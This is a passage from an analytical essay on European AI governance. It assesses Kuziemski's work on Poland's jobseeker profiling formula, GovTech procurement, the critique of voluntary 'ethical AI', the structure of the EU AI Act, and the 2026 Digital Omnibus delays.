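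The Polish evidence also suggests that the formula gave the ministry control over clerks as well as jobseekers. Before 2014, clerks in local job centres already decided who got scarce help. The formula shifted much of that power to the ministry, which reported in 2015 that differences between clerks' criteria had shrunk significantly. People in profile II had to cooperate or risk losing all their entitlements, but those in profile III no longer had to look for work and got almost nothing from the state, which is closer to abandonment than control.

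A stronger test would compare similar people with and without the system. For example, the ministry could have distributed training by profile in some job centres and let clerks decide in others, then checked who found work and who lost access to help. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much harm came from the formula and how much from a shortage of training places.

### A common framework

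Kuziemski and Misuraca call for a common framework to evaluate the impact of public-sector AI. They point out that public services often have no market to show whether an innovation works, so evaluators rely mainly on interviews and surveys. They suggest starting from the Oslo Manual, the OECD's guidelines for collecting data on innovation.

A framework of this kind can help show whether a system saves money or speeds up a service, but it could easily miss the problems in Poland. The formula applied the same criteria everywhere, which the ministry considered a success. To find the problems, an evaluator would have had to ask who chose the target shares, whether the points predicted anything and whether jobseekers could contest their scores. Niklas's 2018 proposals address some of this. He wanted people to have a legal right to learn how a system had assessed them, and suggested that independent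 bodies might have to approve such systems in advance.

The ministry had a first version of the algorithm in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law that was supposed to govern it, and it changed the proportions again in 2015. A single assessment just before launch would have come too late to influence the design and would have missed the 2015 change.

Canada's experience with Chinook suggests that a framework should cover tools according to their effect on people, whatever the technology. The 2020 article's loose terminology is an advantage here, because a framework for all automated decision-making would have included the Polish formula. Kuziemski and Misuraca also saw that officials shouldn't assess systems alone, and they credit universities and civil society in Canada and Poland with a crucial role in examining a system's goals, purchase and use.

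### Buying from start-ups

Kuziemski returned to how governments buy technology in two JRC reports published in 2022. Both are about GovTech, which they define as governments buying innovative technology from start-ups and other small firms to improve public services. *GovTech Practices in the EU* (Kuziemski, Mergel and colleagues, 2022) is based on 12 expert interviews, mostly with people in government, and six national programmes, in Poland, Lithuania, Ireland, Estonia, Scotland and Austria. *Scoping GovTech dynamics in the EU* (Mergel, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) is based on a review of 35 academic articles and interviews with a wider group that included start-up founders.

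They found that a few large suppliers dominate the market. Governments depend on old software that newcomers must build around, and tenders often require a turnover that start-ups don't have. Many programmes therefore hold competitions in which a public body describes a problem and small firms propose solutions. The winner may receive money, a pilot project or access to public infrastructure.

Kuziemski and colleagues advise programmes to set clear goals, stay close to political leaders and provide public money where private investors don't. They also recommend technical standards that let small firms connect their products to existing systems, and suggest a platform where EU governments could find partners for joint purchases. One of their model programmes, GovTech Polska, was based in the Polish prime minister's Chancellery and reported directly to him. Kuziemski had once advised the Chancellery,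 though it is unclear whether he worked on GovTech.

Some of this advice could ease the double bind. A ministry with several possible suppliers can insist on seeing how a product works, and can replace it if it causes harm. A small pilot lets officials find mistakes before they affect the whole country, which fits the precautionary approach of Kuziemski's 2018 essay. The reports also stress that governments need their own experts to judge what they buy.

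But GovTech also gives the state another conflict of interest, because a government that funds a start-up, buys its first product and hopes it will grow has a reason to overlook the product's faults. None of the nine lessons in the report by Kuziemski and colleagues covers how to check software for harm to the people it affects. Under the heading "Rules do not apply", the report encourages programmes to embrace clashes with internal rules and use them to test new procedures. This may be harmless when the rule concerns paperwork for bidders, but in Poland a procedural rule about where the law must list personal data ended the profiling system.

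Better procurement would not have prevented that system, since the ministry developed the questionnaire and formula itself, probably to save money. Governments have also not taken up GovTech on a large scale. The Lisbon Council's *Achieving the Digital Double Dividend* (2025) reported that they still rarely bought innovative services from start-ups. In November 2025 the Friedrich Naumann Foundation found that national programmes remained fragmented and that local and regional authorities, where most of the experiments take place, made too little use of EU funds.

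## From voluntary ethics to binding law, 2018 to 2026

On June 26, 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply, the European University Institute's School of Transnational Governance held a policy dialogue on AI. Kuziemski and the legal scholar Przemysław Pałka drew lessons from it in a short brief, *AI governance post-GDPR* (Kuziemski and Pałka, 2019). The brief starts from the fact that AI owed its recent success to machine learning on large amounts of data. Governing AI therefore means making rules for how people collect and use information, as well as for the design of algorithms and access to them. The EU already had comprehensive rules on the use of information in the GDPR.

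Regulators and judges later used the GDPR in this way. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling narrowed the gap the GDPR had left for software that only makes recommendations. But data law is less useful for regulating how well a program works. A vendor can obtain and store job applicants' details lawfully and still sell software that ranks the applicants badly.

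The Commission, meanwhile, had turned to voluntary principles. Its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence first met the day after the policy dialogue. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list ethics guidelines and a policy and investment strategy among the group's planned work. The group's 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. In April 2019 they published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", defined as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines contained seven requirements, such as human oversight and transparency, but companies did not have to meet them.

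### The case against "ethical AI"

A year later Kuziemski attacked this approach in "The False Promise of 'Ethical AI'", which Project Syndicate published on April 24, 2020. By "ethical AI" he means the effort to steer AI through voluntary principles and good practice instead of binding law. He argues that it appeals to governments because it lets them put off choosing between protecting citizens and saving money, the double bind he described with Misuraca that year.

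Kuziemski argues that ethics distracts policymakers from the main issues. He cites a review by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he was then an affiliate, of about 50 sets of AI principles (the published version covers 36). The review found that the principles converge on eight themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness. He points out that unequal power and climate change are missing, and concludes that the experts are an insular group.

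The Commission's guidelines, which he criticises next, do mention both. One of their seven requirements is societal and environmental well-being, and they recommend particular attention to imbalances of power, such as those between employers and workers. Employers could ignore this advice, and a better list of principles would not have changed that.

Kuziemski also thinks the Commission may have lost its credibility as a regulator because of the Expert Group. He quotes one of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who criticized the guidelines as "ethical white-washing" in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Metzinger had wanted them to include "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The group reduced these to "critical concerns" under pressure from its industry members. Kuziemski leaves out that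 Metzinger, in the same article, also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

His most persuasive objection is that voluntary ethics hides political disagreement. Talk of "fairness" suggests that everyone agrees on what is fair and that engineers only need to adjust the software. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which loan applicants will default. In group A, 50 of every 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the program catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it rejects would have defaulted. By those two measures, it treats the groups equally.

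In group A, however, the bank rejects 10 of the 50 people who would have repaid, or 20%. In group B it rejects 4 of 80, or 5%. A reliable applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be rejected. Unless the bank can predict defaults perfectly, it can equalise those error rates only by letting one of the other two measures differ between the groups. A guideline requiring fairness does not settle which measure should count most, because that is a dispute over values.

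Kuziemski instead proposes "granular, context-specific regulatory and enforcement instruments" with democratic backing. He also wants governments to enforce existing laws better and to let citizens and civil society argue over the values at stake. He borrows the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's distinction between two waves of algorithmic accountability. First-wave reformers improve existing systems, for example by making face recognition work equally well on all faces. Second-wave critics ask who should hold such power, and whether the police should use face recognition at all.

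### Did the guidelines prepare the way for law?

By the time the essay appeared, the Commission had moved beyond voluntary ethics. In February 2020 it had published a white paper proposing binding rules for high-risk AI, and in April 2021 it proposed the AI Act. According to the proposal, the duties for high-risk systems derived from the Expert Group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final law contains binding counterparts to the guidelines' provisions on human oversight, robustness, data governance, transparency and accountability.

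This is good evidence that the guidelines served as a draft for legislation, though it does not prove that the Commission needed them. The Commission took many of the Act's mechanisms from EU product safety law, which is decades older, and might have legislated sooner without an ethics phase. Still, that phase did not erode the Commission's ability to regulate, as Kuziemski had feared it would.

His complaint about the climate has held up better, since the Act leaves the environmental impact of most AI systems to voluntary codes of conduct. Metzinger's red lines had mixed success. The Act bans social scoring but does not cover military AI. The Expert Group deserves some credit for the ban because it recommended one in June 2019. In the same document, it called for a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks, as Kuziemski had a year earlier.

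Kuziemski was friendlier to ethics initiatives in 2017, when he welcomed two and objected only that governments were not involved. By 2020 governments were involved, and he complained that they were using ethics as a substitute for law. The two positions are compatible, but he had learned that government involvement mattered less than what governments did.

### AI exceptionalism

Kuziemski blames the popularity of voluntary ethics partly on "AI exceptionalism", the belief that AI needs standards unlike those for any other technology. He argues that this belief moves debate from public arenas into closed groups of experts and lets companies look responsible while the law stays lax.

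Rejecting exceptionalism fits his 2018 essay, which borrowed a rule from environmental law. It is harder to reconcile with his 2017 claim that AI will change what it means to be human, or with his and Misuraca's view that algorithms have side effects that older software lacks. He could resolve the tension by arguing that a new kind of technology can still be held to existing standards. A new drug may work unlike any before it, but its maker still has to show in trials that it is safe and effective. Likewise, a hiring program may rank people in a new way, but employers still owe applicants equal treatment.

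His claim that special standards shut out the public is weaker. The AI Act is a special law, and it drew far more public attention than the EU's rules for lifts or machinery, which experts also shape. A law for AI alone has a different drawback, because it has to define AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Poland's profiling formula would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although a machine-learning model that did the same job would probably count as high-risk. Canada avoided this problem by writing its directive for automated decisions of any kind.

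### How the AI Act works

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It is risk-based regulation, in which duties become stricter as the estimated risk of a use increases. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk.

| Risk | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, untargeted scraping of photographs for face databases | Bans the practice |
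| High | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Sets strict duties for providers and users |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires providers or users to disclose that AI is involved |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | Adds no specific duties |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not fit a scheme based on uses, so Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, added a separate chapter for them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the law regulates these models by their capabilities. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

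Under the high-risk rules, the vendor of a hiring program must manage the program's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the program so that a person can oversee it. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the vendor then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the label also used on toys. If the vendor follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

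Before using most high-risk systems, public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights, identifying who might be harmed and how those people can complain. They must also arrange human oversight, tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, and register its use in an EU database.

But governments also wrote exceptions for themselves, as one would expect from a state in a double bind. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the database. Police may still use live face recognition in public places for certain purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack, and the Act does not cover national security. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply.

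### The Digital Omnibus

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing and simplifying them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the agreed text on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The table shows the main dates, based on White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the Parliament's timeline.

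| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring or credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
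| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's legislators cited as their reasons delays in standards and in national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Companies could legally have complied without the standards, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

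The delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime less protected. When the Commission made its proposal, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Discrimination law and the GDPR still protect borrowers, but neither requires the vendor to complete the Act's checks before selling the model. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start is therefore likely to exempt more products.

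The Omnibus also requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it as before. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software which merely makes a product more convenient does not count as high-risk. But it expanded the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. The new ban covers apps designed to make sexual images without consent, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce them if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. This gives providers a clear responsibility of the kind Kuziemski wanted.

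Critics who think the Act requires too much saw this as a missed opportunity. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. White & Case likewise advise businesses that the longer deadlines do not materially reduce the work of compliance. The Commission's separate proposals to amend the GDPR could matter as much, if Kuziemski and Pałka are right that rules on data also govern AI. One would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the proposals in July 2026.

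### The Act and Kuziemski's criteria

Kuziemski appears to have published nothing on the AI Act, so the following comparison applies criteria from his essays and is not his own verdict.

He wanted rules that authorities could enforce, and the Act formally provides them. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But member states had until August 2025 to designate the national authorities that would impose such fines, and only nine of the 27 had officially done so by early 2026, according to the think tank interface in *Building a centralised national AI authority*. No authority can use the high-risk rules against the vendor of a biased hiring program before December 2027.

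The Act is also more sensitive to context than the 2019 guidelines, because its duties depend on what a system is for. The legal scholar Martin Ebers nevertheless argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of it are not really risk-based. He objects that legislators fixed the categories in advance, relied on little empirical evidence and did not weigh risks against benefits. The high-risk list includes, for instance, software that prices life or health insurance but not software that prices car insurance, regardless of which does more harm in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the same application can pose different risks in different settings.

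Judging every system separately would be more accurate, but providers would not know in advance which rules applied to them. As a compromise, the Act lets a provider declare that a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a minor task, such as preparing files for a human decision. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The weakness is that the provider makes the initial judgement and has an interest in finding its own system exempt.

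The same weakness affects the burden on developers. In 2018 Kuziemski wanted to shift responsibility to the creators of algorithms, and the Act makes vendors of high-risk systems document that they meet its requirements before selling them. But most vendors assess themselves, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this undermines the Act's formal accountability. Independent checks on every product would be slow and expensive, particularly while the EU is short of bodies qualified to make them. Outside review could start with the systems public authorities use to decide on benefits, because people can't go to another provider for those decisions.

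The Act requires vendors to look for bias but does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or which of the bank's measures of fairness should come first. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. If they do, technical committees will make some of the political choices that Kuziemski wanted to bring into the open.

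He also wanted a voice for the people AI affects. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes it as the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, considers the process technocratic. He argues that industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the text, while ordinary citizens and nonprofits had little access to the consultations.

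His claim about access is too strong. The Commission received 1,215 contributions to its 2020 consultation, including 406 from individuals, 352 from businesses and their associations and 160 from civil society. But responding did not guarantee influence, and the people most at risk were unlikely to respond, since they often learn that an algorithm matters to them only after it has harmed them. Alrawi mentions one such person, Franciska Manuputty, a single mother whom the Dutch tax authorities wrongly ordered to repay €30,000 in the childcare benefits scandal.

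Under the Act, such a person can complain to a national authority and, for many high-risk systems, ask for an explanation of a decision. She has no right to take part in deciding whether an agency should use the system. The preamble suggests that agencies could consult representatives of affected groups when they assess a system's impact, but does not oblige them to. Alrawi would require countries to hold public forums, such as citizens' assemblies, before adopting their plans for implementing the Act. Poland's plan for a new AI regulator includes a Social Council for AI, but the council would be advisory.
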